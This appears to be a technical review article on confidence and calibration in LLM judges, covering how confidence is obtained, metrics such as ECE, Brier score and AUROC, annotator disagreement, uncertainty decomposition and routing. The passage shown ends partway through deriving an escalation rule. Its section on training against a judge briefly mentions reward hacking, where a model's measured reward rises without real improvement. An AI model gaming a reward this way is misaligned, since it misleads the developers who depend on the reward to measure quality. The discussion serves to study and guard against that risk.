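# Calibrated confidence in LLM judges and its value for routing, filtering and training

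## What a judge's confidence is and how it is checked

An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's output or picks the better of two outputs. Developers use such judges because human graders are slow and expensive. The judge's confidence is the probability it assigns to its verdict being correct. For example, a judge might read a question and two answers, then return "A" with a confidence of 0.9. If that number is trustworthy, about nine in ten verdicts given 0.9 are right, and whoever runs the judge can plan for the one in ten that are wrong. If only about six in ten are right, the 0.9 does harm because it gives people a reason to stop checking.

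*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name "LLM-as-a-judge" and described three formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer. In reference-guided grading, it also receives a correct solution, which helps with mathematics. Pairwise comparison gets unwieldy when there are many models to rank, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, while single scores can miss small differences and tend to shift when the judge model changes. Pairwise judges are also biased by the order of the answers. When GPT-4 compared deliberately similar answers, it gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time, and a verdict that changes with the order hardly warrants a confidence of 0.9. Zheng and colleagues therefore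 ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won both times.

Some judges now return only a verdict and its probabilities. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) test one such judge, a hosted service called JEV. It generates no text and gives a probability for every permitted label. They take the largest probability as the confidence.

### Where the verdicts go

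The simplest use of a judge's verdicts is evaluation, such as ranking models or checking whether a new version beats the old one. Training also uses verdicts, and its calculations can include the judge's confidence.

The standard recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model, a model that gives a response a numerical score, to agree with those comparisons. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards responses that score well, with a penalty for straying too far from where it started. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, write the usual link between scores and preferences as

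$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response, $y_l$ the other one and $r$ the reward. Only the gap between the two scores matters.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces human labellers with an LLM judge. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on summarisation and helpful dialogue. Human raters liked the results about equally, and AI labelling cost an estimated tenth or less as much. The judge produced soft labels, such as 0.6 for one response and 0.4 for the other, which were used to train the reward model with a cross-entropy loss. For a soft label $q$, the loss is smallest when $\sigma(\text{gap}) = q$, or equivalently when the gap is $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. This gap is 0.41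 for a label of 0.6 and 2.20 for a label of 0.9. If the judge gives 0.9 when the correct label is 0.6, it trains the reward model towards a gap more than five times too large.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a way to train on preference pairs with a simple cross-entropy loss and no reinforcement learning. The trick is algebraic. Under the penalised RLHF objective, the best possible model $\pi^*$ is proportional to the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Solving for $r$ gives $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. What remains is a loss on the model's own probabilities:

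$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

In this plain form, each pair has only a winner and a loser, so a verdict at 0.51 confidence counts as much as one at 0.99.

Lee and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning without a reward model. Their judge rated each response from 1 to 10. They averaged the ten possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it, then rescaled the result to run from −1 to 1 and used it as the reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a more recent extension, rubric-based rewards, which apply this kind of training to areas where no program can check the answer.

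### Ways to obtain the number

A judge's confidence can come from at least five places, and they differ in cost and in what access they require.

- A stated number. The prompt asks for a verdict and a probability together. This takes one call and works with any model behind an API.
- The probability of the verdict token. Where the judge answers "A" or "B", the model has internal scores (logits) $l_A$ and $l_B$ for the two, and the confidence is the larger of $e^{l_A}/(e^{l_A}+e^{l_B})$ and its complement. Lee and colleagues averaged the two orders of presentation. The method needs a provider that exposes these values, and it fits short answers better than long reasoning, which has often settled the matter before the verdict token arrives.
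- Agreement over repeated samples. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, put the same comparison to a judge ten times with some randomness switched on, took the majority verdict, and used its share of the ten as the confidence.
- Agreement over a panel. Several different models judge the same case, and the share (or the confidence-weighted share) behind the winning verdict becomes the number. The same paper goes a step further and has another model read the panel's verdicts and critiques before it decides.
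- A probe on hidden states. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, fit a linear model to the judge's internal activations at the last token, using verdicts already marked right or wrong. It adds almost no computation, but requires access to the model's internals and a labelled dataset, and may need refitting whenever the judge changes.

Repeated sampling is a crude way to measure a judge's confidence. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, calculates that estimating a probability to within $\pm\varepsilon$ at 95% confidence requires $0.96/\varepsilon^2$ samples in the worst case, or 97 samples for $\pm 0.10$ and 385 for $\pm 0.05$. By the same formula, ten samples give about $\pm 0.31$. Repeated sampling also estimates how repeatable a verdict is, rather than how likely it is to be correct. A judge with a steady bias towards long answers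 may return the same wrong verdict ten times out of ten.

A stated confidence is also not simply the token probability put into words. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) distinguishes two accounts of where the number comes from. The model may read it off the signals that produced the answer, or it may compute it separately by evaluating the answer afterwards. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) found that stated confidence was a much better predictor of whether a model would later stand by its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right, for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Kumaran studied models answering questions, not judging answers, but the result is a reason to be careful with any judge whose confidence is obtained by asking for it.

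Older evidence is more favorable to stated confidence. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that for chat models of that time, such as GPT-4, stated confidence usually matched actual accuracy more closely than probabilities estimated from ten samples did. But stated figures also tend to bunch on round numbers, a problem that *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes in earlier work. If nearly every verdict comes with a confidence of 90 or 95, there are few useful places to set a threshold.

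### Calibration

A judge is calibrated when its confidence matches observed frequency. Collect every verdict that came with 0.8, and 80% of them turn out right; the same holds at 0.6, at 0.95 and everywhere else. With $C$ for the confidence and $Y=1$ for a right verdict,

$$P(Y = 1 \mid C = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

Checking this takes labelled cases, where somebody already knows which verdict is right. (For a question of taste it is less obvious what "right" means.) Since few exact values recur often enough to check one by one, the usual measure groups verdicts into bins of similar confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over those bins, weighted by how many verdicts each holds:

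$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\big|.$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of verdicts in bin $b$, $N$ is the total number of verdicts, and $\text{acc}(b)$ and $\text{conf}(b)$ are the accuracy and mean confidence in the bin. For example, suppose the judge gave ten verdicts, five with confidence 0.9 and five with confidence 0.6.

| Confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
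|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. Because this judge is overconfident in both bins, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy, 0.75 − 0.6 = 0.15. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports this signed difference next to the ECE because it shows the direction of the error. The signed difference can also hide errors, because overconfidence in one bin cancels underconfidence in another.

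Bins can hide errors in the same way. If the verdicts at 0.9 in the example were instead right 80% of the time, and an equal number at 0.6 were right 70% of the time, the ECE would be 0.10 with two bins. With one wide bin, mean confidence and accuracy would both be 0.75, so the ECE would be zero. Small samples are also a problem, because a single verdict in a bin of five changes the bin's accuracy by 0.2. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without the bin widths and the number of cases.

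The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

A lower score is better. In the table, the four right verdicts at 0.9 confidence contribute 0.01 each, and the wrong one contributes 0.81. At 0.6 confidence, the two right verdicts contribute 0.16 each, and the three wrong ones contribute 0.36 each. The total is 2.25, which divided by the ten verdicts gives a score of 0.225.

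The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Roitman gives the example of an event whose true probability is 0.7. A forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21, while an overconfident 0.9 and a hedging 0.5 both have an expected score of 0.25 (lower is better). In general, the expected score of a forecast $p$ is $p^*(1-p^*) + (p - p^*)^2$, where $p^*$ is the true probability, so an inaccurate forecast raises the expected score by the square of its error. Radharapu and colleagues train their probe on the Brier score because it is a proper scoring rule.

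### Discrimination

Calibration doesn't measure how well a judge's confidence separates its correct verdicts from its wrong ones, which matters a great deal in practice. A judge that is right 75% of the time and attaches 0.75 to every verdict is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its confidence is no better than random selection for choosing which verdicts to check. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues make the same point about a coin-flipping system that always outputs 50%, and conclude that ECE "completely fails" to capture what they call discriminative power.

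Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right verdicts above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1.0 means it is perfect. The ten verdicts in the table make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong verdict. The right verdict has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong verdict has it in 2, and the other 10 are ties, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71.

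Two other judges, B and C, each give 100 verdicts and have the same accuracy as the constant judge. Judge B attaches a confidence of 0.9 to 50 verdicts, of which 45 are right, and 0.6 to the other 50, of which 30 are right. Judge C gives the same verdicts but attaches 0.99 where B attaches 0.9 and 0.95 where B attaches 0.6.

| Judge | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 0.75 | 75% | 0 | 0.188 | 0.50 |
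| B: 0.9 or 0.6 | 75% | 0 | 0.165 | 0.70 |
| C: 0.99 or 0.95 | 75% | 0.22 | 0.230 | 0.70 |

A reviewer who rechecks the less confident half of B's verdicts finds 20 of the 25 errors. With A, the reviewer has to pick fifty at random and finds 12 or 13. C is as good as B for this purpose, even though its ECE and Brier score are the worst of the three. But someone who accepts every verdict with confidence above 0.9 will accept all of C's.

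Afrin and Shihab (2026) state in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that a strictly increasing rescaling of the confidence leaves AUROC unchanged. A good AUROC is therefore no evidence of calibration. The rule also shows that poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. With some labelled verdicts, we can learn that C is right 90% of the time when it reports 0.99 and 60% of the time when it reports 0.95, and replace its scores with those rates. Relabelling can't fix A, which gives every verdict the same confidence, because all its verdicts would still share one score.

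The Brier score combines the two properties, but it can be split into parts. For the ten verdicts, the squared calibration gaps, weighted by bin, come to 0.025. The bins' accuracies each differ from the overall 0.6 by 0.2, which lowers the score by 0.04. The remaining part, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, depends only on how often the judge is right overall, so adjusting its confidence doesn't change it. The total is 0.025 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.225, as before. Different mixtures can give the same total, so it helps to compare several measures. Li and colleagues report ECE, Brier score and AUROC together.

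All of these figures depend on the cases being judged, because calibration is, as Afrin and Shihab put it, local to a distribution and not a fixed property of the judge. Suppose a judge reports 0.95 confidence in nearly every verdict. On an easy benchmark where it is right 93% of the time, it looks almost perfectly calibrated. On a hard one where it is right 65% of the time, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.30, although the judge is the same. A correction fitted on the easy cases would not work on the hard ones.

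### What each use asks of the number

Routing sends doubtful verdicts to a stronger judge or to a person. If the review budget is fixed, say at the least confident fifth of cases, only the ranking matters, so discrimination is the right measure. Calibration matters when the threshold is based on the probability of error. Suppose an uncaught error costs \$50, a review costs \$4, and the reviewer is always right. Review is then worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 8%, so a verdict at 0.9 confidence goes to the reviewer and one at 0.95 does not. If only 60% of verdicts at 0.95 are correct, the expected loss from accepting each one is \$20.

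Filtering removes doubtful preference labels before training or gives them less weight. Removal depends mostly on how well confidence ranks the labels, and on how much data one is willing to discard. Weights and soft labels use the confidence value itself, so an inflated 0.9 directly affects the reward gap. Filtering also risks removing or down-weighting valid labels, because low confidence may reflect real disagreement between people rather than a labeling error.

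Training against a judge is the most demanding use of its confidence. The model under training keeps producing new outputs, so the confidence has to stay reliable on cases that did not exist when it was checked, and optimisation favours whatever the judge overrates. Lee and colleagues describe a related problem in ordinary RLAIF, where the reward model goes "stale" as the language model moves away from the outputs the reward model learned from. One risk is reward hacking, where the measured reward rises without any gain in what it was meant to measure. Training each generation of models on the outputs of the last also risks model collapse, a loss of quality and variety over the generations. Radharapu and colleagues argue that down-weighting uncertain verdicts guards against both, but they support this claim by citing earlier work. Their own experiments test the judge's confidence on benchmarks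 and do not train a model on its verdicts.

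## What confidence should mean for correctness and for preference

A confidence of 0.6 means different things when a judge compares two proofs and when it compares two poems. If one proof is valid and the other has a gap, one verdict is correct, and 0.6 is the probability that the judge has found it. A better judge would get closer to 1, so the low confidence indicates a substantial risk of error. Readers of the poems, however, may have different tastes. If 60% of them prefer poem A, even a judge that knew everything about those readers would report 0.6 for A.

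Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, define the target of a preference judge as the share of a population that prefers one response, which is also the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers it. With $x$ for the prompt and its two responses, and $h$ for an annotator drawn from the population $p(h)$, the target for A is

$$p^*(x) = \Pr_{h \sim p(h)}\big[A \succ B \mid x, h\big].$$

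Radharapu and colleagues treat a task with a single right answer as the special case where $p^*$ is 0 or 1. This works only if the annotators make no mistakes. If 30 of 100 graders miss the gap in a proof, a judge should still aim for a confidence of 1 that the proof is flawed, not 0.7. Radharapu and colleagues use calibration to flag likely errors in correctness tasks and to preserve valid diversity in preference tasks.

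### Sixty votes out of a hundred

Suppose 100 annotators compare two answers and 60 prefer A. One judge reports 0.95 confidence in A and another reports 0.6. If we score them against the majority label, the 0.95 judge looks far better, with a squared error of (1 − 0.95)² = 0.0025 against 0.16 for the 0.6 judge. Over many pairs with the same split, both judges always pick the majority's choice, so their accuracy is 1 and the 0.6 judge looks badly underconfident.

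If we instead draw one annotator at random for each pair and count that person's choice as the outcome, A wins 60% of the time and the order of the judges reverses.

| Probability given to A | ECE, majority label | Brier score, majority label | ECE, random annotator | Brier score, random annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.35 | 0.3625 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.24 |

No forecast can score below 0.24 in the last column, because nobody can know in advance which annotator will provide the label. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same 60/40 split to point out that a model that gives the majority label 100% confidence has zero calibration error but captures none of the disagreement.

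The 0.95 could still be a good answer to a different question, whether most people prefer A, which does have a right answer. Someone who started with no view and then saw the hundred votes could be about 98% sure that A would also win in the wider population. A prompt that says only "how confident are you in your verdict?" doesn't specify which of the two numbers the judge should give.

Majority labels also tend to come from small panels. If five annotators are drawn at random from a population that prefers A to B by 60/40, B wins the vote 32% of the time.

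### The case against majority labels

Much of the evidence comes from ChaosNLI, a dataset built to study disagreement and introduced in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020). Natural language inference asks whether a statement is definitely correct given some context, definitely incorrect, or neither, and the field had long treated it as a correctness task. Nie and colleagues collected 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items. Of these, 3,113 were items from two standard datasets, SNLI and MNLI, on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed, so ChaosNLI overstates how often people split in general. Carelessness probably does not explain the splits, because workers had to pass an entry test and lost access if they scored below 75% on checks with known answers, which made up about one item in ten. Even so,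 the new majority differed from the old label on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items.

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that calibration to majority labels is ill-posed when people disagree about the labels. They hold that a model that exactly reproduces the human distribution on every item should count as perfectly calibrated. Its top choice is always the majority label, so its accuracy is 1, but its average confidence is below 1 if people disagree on any item. It therefore gets a positive expected calibration error (ECE), which it could reduce only by departing from the human distribution.

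The effect is large in practice. On the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, an oracle that reported the annotators' shares had an ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model, was right on 74% of the items and had an ECE of 0.14. Baan and colleagues then applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the model's logits by one constant fitted on labelled data. RoBERTa's ECE fell to 0.03, while its average distance from the human distribution fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Scaling reduced the number of very bad predictions, but also the number that matched the annotators almost exactly.

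They propose comparing the model with the annotators item by item, but few datasets have the many labels per item that this requires. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, found a way that needs fewer labels. They keep ECE but score it against a randomly drawn annotator, as in the right-hand half of the table above. On ChaosNLI, a larger RoBERTa model had an error of 10.6% by this measure after temperature scaling on majority labels. When they instead fitted the temperature, a single constant, to one annotator's label per item, the error was 2.8%, about as good as the 3.2% they got with the full set of labels. More flexible corrections fitted to majority labels did no better than plain temperature scaling, which suggests that the problem is the labels, not the method.

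Errors can still cancel within a bin. If a judge reports 0.6 for two pairs whose true shares are 0.9 and 0.3, its ECE is zero even though both reports are wrong. The comparison that Baan and colleagues propose would reveal these errors.

Improving a model's calibration to the majority label can move its predictions further from the annotators' labels. In *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026), temperature scaling cut one model's ECE from 0.193 to 0.079 but increased its predictions' distance from the annotators' labels from 0.490 to 0.528. Scaling brought the comparison models' predictions closer to the annotators' labels, so the conflict depends on the model.

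### What people disagree about

Majority voting would be a sensible way to clean up preference labels if most disagreement were noise. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) checked whether it is, using two human preference datasets, MultiPref (10,000 pairs with four annotators each) and HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs with three to five each). Annotators disagreed about the better response in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding cases where every preference was slight. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely causes of disagreement.

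| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request, with each response taking a different reading | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors or made-up content in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| One way of refusing against another | 20% | 0% |
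| Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |

Annotators can disagree about a pair for several reasons, so the columns add up to more than 100%. The samples are small, and the authors agreed moderately about the causes (a Cohen's kappa just under 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Still, taste and unclear requests clearly account for more of the disagreement than errors do. The error row shows that a preference label can also depend on correctness, as when one annotator noticed a false claim and another missed it or thought it minor.

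Even a careful vote count measures people's views imperfectly. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, separate real differences between raters from lapses of attention and from the effect of making raters pick one option when they find both reasonable. A 60/40 result may therefore come from two groups with firm views, or from people who would accept either answer and lean slightly towards A. They propose letting raters select every option they find reasonable. When they tested five commercial models as judges of toxic language, the usual check against one agreed label per item selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one their approach selected.

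Reward models' scores reflect little of this disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2's majority labels and measured the gap between the rewards for the two responses in each pair. The average gap was 1.57 where annotators agreed and 1.22 where they disagreed. It was 1.34 where some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. When the researchers used a small gap to detect disagreement, ordinary reward models had an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. Training on every individual label instead of the majority did not help.

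Predicting a distribution of rewards worked better than predicting a single reward. One of their models gives each response a mean and a variance, and reached an AUROC of 0.62 on MultiPref while picking the preferred response as often as the ordinary version did. Another predicts how annotators would spread their scores from 1 to 5, and reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. Neither AUROC is high.

LLM judges were just as decisive. With a widely used evaluation prompt, the judge declared a winner in 73.8% of the diverging MultiPref pairs and 73.1% of the pairs where annotators agreed. On HelpSteer2 it was a little more hesitant when annotators diverged, declaring a winner in 57.3% of those pairs and 64.6% of the pairs where they agreed. The judge gave verdicts without probabilities, and one that also gave its confidence might have looked better. Where annotators split over whether a model should comply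 or refuse, the judge chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. For unclear requests, responses that covered several readings averaged 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for those that asked for clarification.

### Training a judge to predict the split

Li, Li and colleagues trained two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to write out the probability that one response is better. They trained one version on 5,000 prompts with ten labels each, using imitation of text that contained the average of the ten. They trained the other with reinforcement learning on 50,000 prompts with one label each. Its reward was $1-(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the reported probability and $y$ is the single label, and unreadable outputs received zero. This reward is one minus the Brier score, so its average is highest when the judge reports the true share. In the 60/40 example, reporting 0.6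 gives an average reward of 0.76, while reporting 0.95 gives 0.64. The judge can therefore learn to report the split even when each training pair has only one label.

| Method (Gemma-2-9B) | Squared error from target share | ECE | Agreement with majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no training | 0.126 | 0.118 | 77.7% |
| Token probabilities with temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.083 | 80.7% |
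| Imitation, ten labels per prompt | 0.097 | 0.097 | 83.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, one label per prompt | 0.076 | 0.088 | 87.1% |

On Qwen, reinforcement learning halved the squared error, from 0.182 to 0.089. It also made the judge much less sensitive to the order of the answers, raising how often it gave the same verdict in both orders from 50% to 90%. Both methods used the same total number of labels, so a wider range of prompts seems to help more than a precise target for each one. In a further run, reinforcement learning did worse on the smaller set with ten labels per prompt than on the larger set with one, which supports this interpretation.

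There are two reasons for caution. The ECE column uses majority labels, so it has the flaw that Baan and colleagues describe, and temperature scaling's slightly lower ECE on Gemma isn't evidence that it fits people better. The "annotators" were a single model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, prompted to take on personas such as a safety advocate or a champion of concision, so the experiment shows that a judge can learn a given distribution but not that the distribution matches any human population. In a test on 1,000 pairs, each labelled by three human experts, the trained Gemma agreed with the majority 73.2% of the time, against 66.5% for GPT-4, but agreement with a majority doesn't test the predicted split.

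*Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) uses human ratings throughout. It leaves the judge's weights unchanged and adds a learned correction to its hidden activations at one layer. Across 14 benchmarks, an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B had an average Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.565 from the human ratings, where 0 is a perfect match and 0.83 is the maximum. The best correction applied to the judge's outputs reduced this to 0.377, and the hidden-state correction reduced it to 0.352. The distance fell from 0.371 to 0.198 on ChaosNLI, but only from 0.542 to 0.432 on HelpSteer2. Part of the remaining distance on HelpSteer2 is noise, because three to five votes give only a rough estimate of the true distribution of ratings.

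Skill at judging correctness doesn't automatically carry over to predicting how annotators will split. Ni and colleagues compared reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. On items where between a third and a half of annotators dissented, the reasoning models predicted the split better in only 18% of 50 matched comparisons. In a small sample the researchers read by hand, the reasoning models mostly assumed everyone would apply the guidelines the same way. The method used to get the prediction mattered even more. On these divided items, asking a model directly how annotators would split beat counting its verdicts over ten samples in 98% of comparisons. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

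### Ignorance and disagreement

A single probability doesn't show whether a disagreement between annotators would persist with more labels. Two ChaosNLI items had the same split among their original five annotators: three accepted the statement and two chose "neither". In one item, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. In the other, a person glides with a huge parachute, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety. After a hundred votes, the headphones item stood at 93 to 7 for "neither", and the parachute item at 50 to 50.

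Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread in people's answers, which more labels don't remove. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a fair coin, for which no amount of further data would improve on a forecast of 50% for heads. Epistemic uncertainty is the judge's ignorance of how people's answers are spread, which more labels can reduce. In a correctness judgment the target is a single fact, so all of the judge's uncertainty is epistemic. A preference judgment can have both kinds. Li, Li and colleagues acknowledge that the probability their judges report is closer to the aleatoric kind. A reported 0.6 is the predicted split, and a reader can't tell from it whether that prediction is a good estimate or a guess.

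Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates the two with a small statistical model. It represents what we know about the annotators' shares $p$ as a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about shares that add up to one. The distribution is centred on the judge's prediction $\hat q$ and has a weight $\lambda$, called the trust, which gives the number of human labels the prediction is worth. New labels, with counts $c$, are simply added:

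$$p \sim \text{Dir}(\lambda \hat q), \qquad p \mid c \sim \text{Dir}(\lambda \hat q + c).$$

A regression estimates the trust for each item from features such as the judge's stated confidence, how much its prediction changes when the prompt is reworded, and how similar the item is to ones that people have already labelled. It needs only the labels already collected and no further calls to the judge. With $m$ for the mean of the updated distribution, $H$ for entropy and $y$ for one further label, the total uncertainty splits into

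$$\underbrace{H(m)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[H(p) \mid c]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y; p \mid c)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The last term is how much we expect one more label to tell us about the annotators. For example, a judge might predict 60/40 with a prediction worth five labels, and we might then add a hundred votes that also split 60/40.

| Evidence | Dirichlet parameters | Expected share for A | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
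|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's prediction alone | 3, 2 | 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.583 | 0.090 |
| Prediction plus 100 votes | 63, 42 | 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.668 | 0.005 |

A system that sends the highest-entropy items to people would give these two cases equal priority, even though another vote would add almost nothing in the second.

Lail first tested the model on 500 imaginary three-sided dice with known biases, using a recent OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-terra, as the judge. The judge read a description of each die, predicted how 100 rolls would come out, and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. The descriptions ranged from no information to nearly complete information. Up to ten actual rolls then served as the human labels. The error below is the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and true shares, and ranges from 0 to 2.

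| Information in the description | Judge's error | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 90.9 |
| Weak: the die is weighted | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| Directional | 0.34 | 59.1 |
| Strong | 0.007 | 14.8 |

An appendix to the paper gives an error of 0.41 for the directional descriptions. The judge reported its highest confidence, 90.9, when it knew nothing about the die, and 14.8 when it was almost exactly right. It may have been certain that an even split is the best guess for an unknown die, which would be reasonable, but its confidence was useless as a guide to the size of the error. Sending the least confident predictions for checking did no better than choosing predictions at random.

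The model's own estimates did much better. The epistemic estimate had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the judge's true error and 0.08 with the true spread of the rolls. The aleatoric estimate had a correlation of 0.45 with the spread and −0.12 with the error. But the regression was given which of the four kinds of description each die had, and a real deployment would rarely have such a clean signal of what information the judge has. The experiment also couldn't test whether the split leads to better decisions, because this judge predicted equal shares when it lacked information about a die, so total entropy selected nearly the same dice.

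The second experiment used the 3,113 SNLI and MNLI items in ChaosNLI. The judge's stated confidence averaged 90.3, while its average error was 0.458, almost three times the 0.158 that comes from the limited number of annotators alone. Each item started with between zero and ten human labels. Lail then compared rules for choosing which tenth of the items would receive more labels, measuring the total error those labels removed. Ranking by the epistemic part removed 15.0 units, 83% more than the 8.2 removed by ranking by the entropy of the judge's prediction. Ranking by the judge's stated confidence removed 8.1, so neither entropy nor stated confidence did better here than random choice, which removed 8.3.

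But a rule that picked the items with the fewest labels removed 14.3 units, and the difference from 15.0 is well within the noise. The two did similarly because the regression gave the judge's prediction about the same weight on every item, equal to roughly five labels, so its ranking mostly followed the label counts. Lail had planned the main test around a related score for the value of one more label. Ranking by that score removed 12.7 units, and its advantage over entropy was inconclusive. The experiment is good evidence against ranking by entropy when some items already have more labels than others, but little evidence that the method can identify, on real data, which items a judge predicts poorly for lack of knowledge. Testing this would take a dataset with many human labels per item, where the judge's knowledge is much better for some kinds of item than others, and Lail knows of no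 public one.

### Where each doubtful case should go

When a correctness judgment is in doubt, the natural next step is a stronger judge, since there is a right answer and a more capable model is more likely to find it. A stronger judge can also help with a preference judgment, but only by predicting the population's preferences better. If the true split is 60/40, the best confidence it can report is 0.6, and a cascade that escalates the case until some judge reports 0.95 will end up with the most overconfident judge's answer. Preference pairs where one response may contain a false claim need a correctness check first, because people may disagree much less once they all know about the error.

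Paying more people to label a pair is worthwhile when the predicted split rests on little evidence, as with an unfamiliar kind of request that has few or no human labels. The standard error of an observed share is $\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)/m}$ for $m$ votes. For a 60/40 pair, this is 0.22 with five votes, 0.10 with 25 and 0.05 with 100. Because a precise estimate for one pair takes many votes, collecting them makes sense mainly when a decision depends on that pair. For training or recalibrating a judge, the results from Tao and colleagues and from Li, Li and colleagues both support collecting one label on each of many pairs.

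When there is good evidence that people are split, say 60/40 in favor of A, the label should stay soft. Deleting the pair discards correct information about what people like, and labelling A the winner teaches the reward model a preference that 40% of people don't share. Evaluation is different because a benchmark needs a winner. Zhang and colleagues recommend leaving divisive prompts out of general capability tests.

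Some disagreements among raters are for the developer to settle. If a company has decided that its model should refuse whenever any user would consider the request unsafe, whether a response follows that rule is a correctness judgment. A 60/40 vote for complying doesn't make complying 60% likely to be correct.

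## What theory says calibration can and cannot buy

Passing a doubtful verdict to a better reviewer pays only when the expected saving exceeds the cost of the review. Let $q$ be the probability that the judge's verdict is right, $r$ the probability that the reviewer's would be, $L$ the loss from a wrong verdict and $c$ the cost of a review. Accepting the judge's verdict has an expected loss of $(1-q)L$. Escalating has an expected loss of $c + (1-r)L$, because the reviewer can be wrong too. Escalation is cheaper when

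$$(1-q)L > c + (1-r)L, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q < r - \frac{c}{L}.$$

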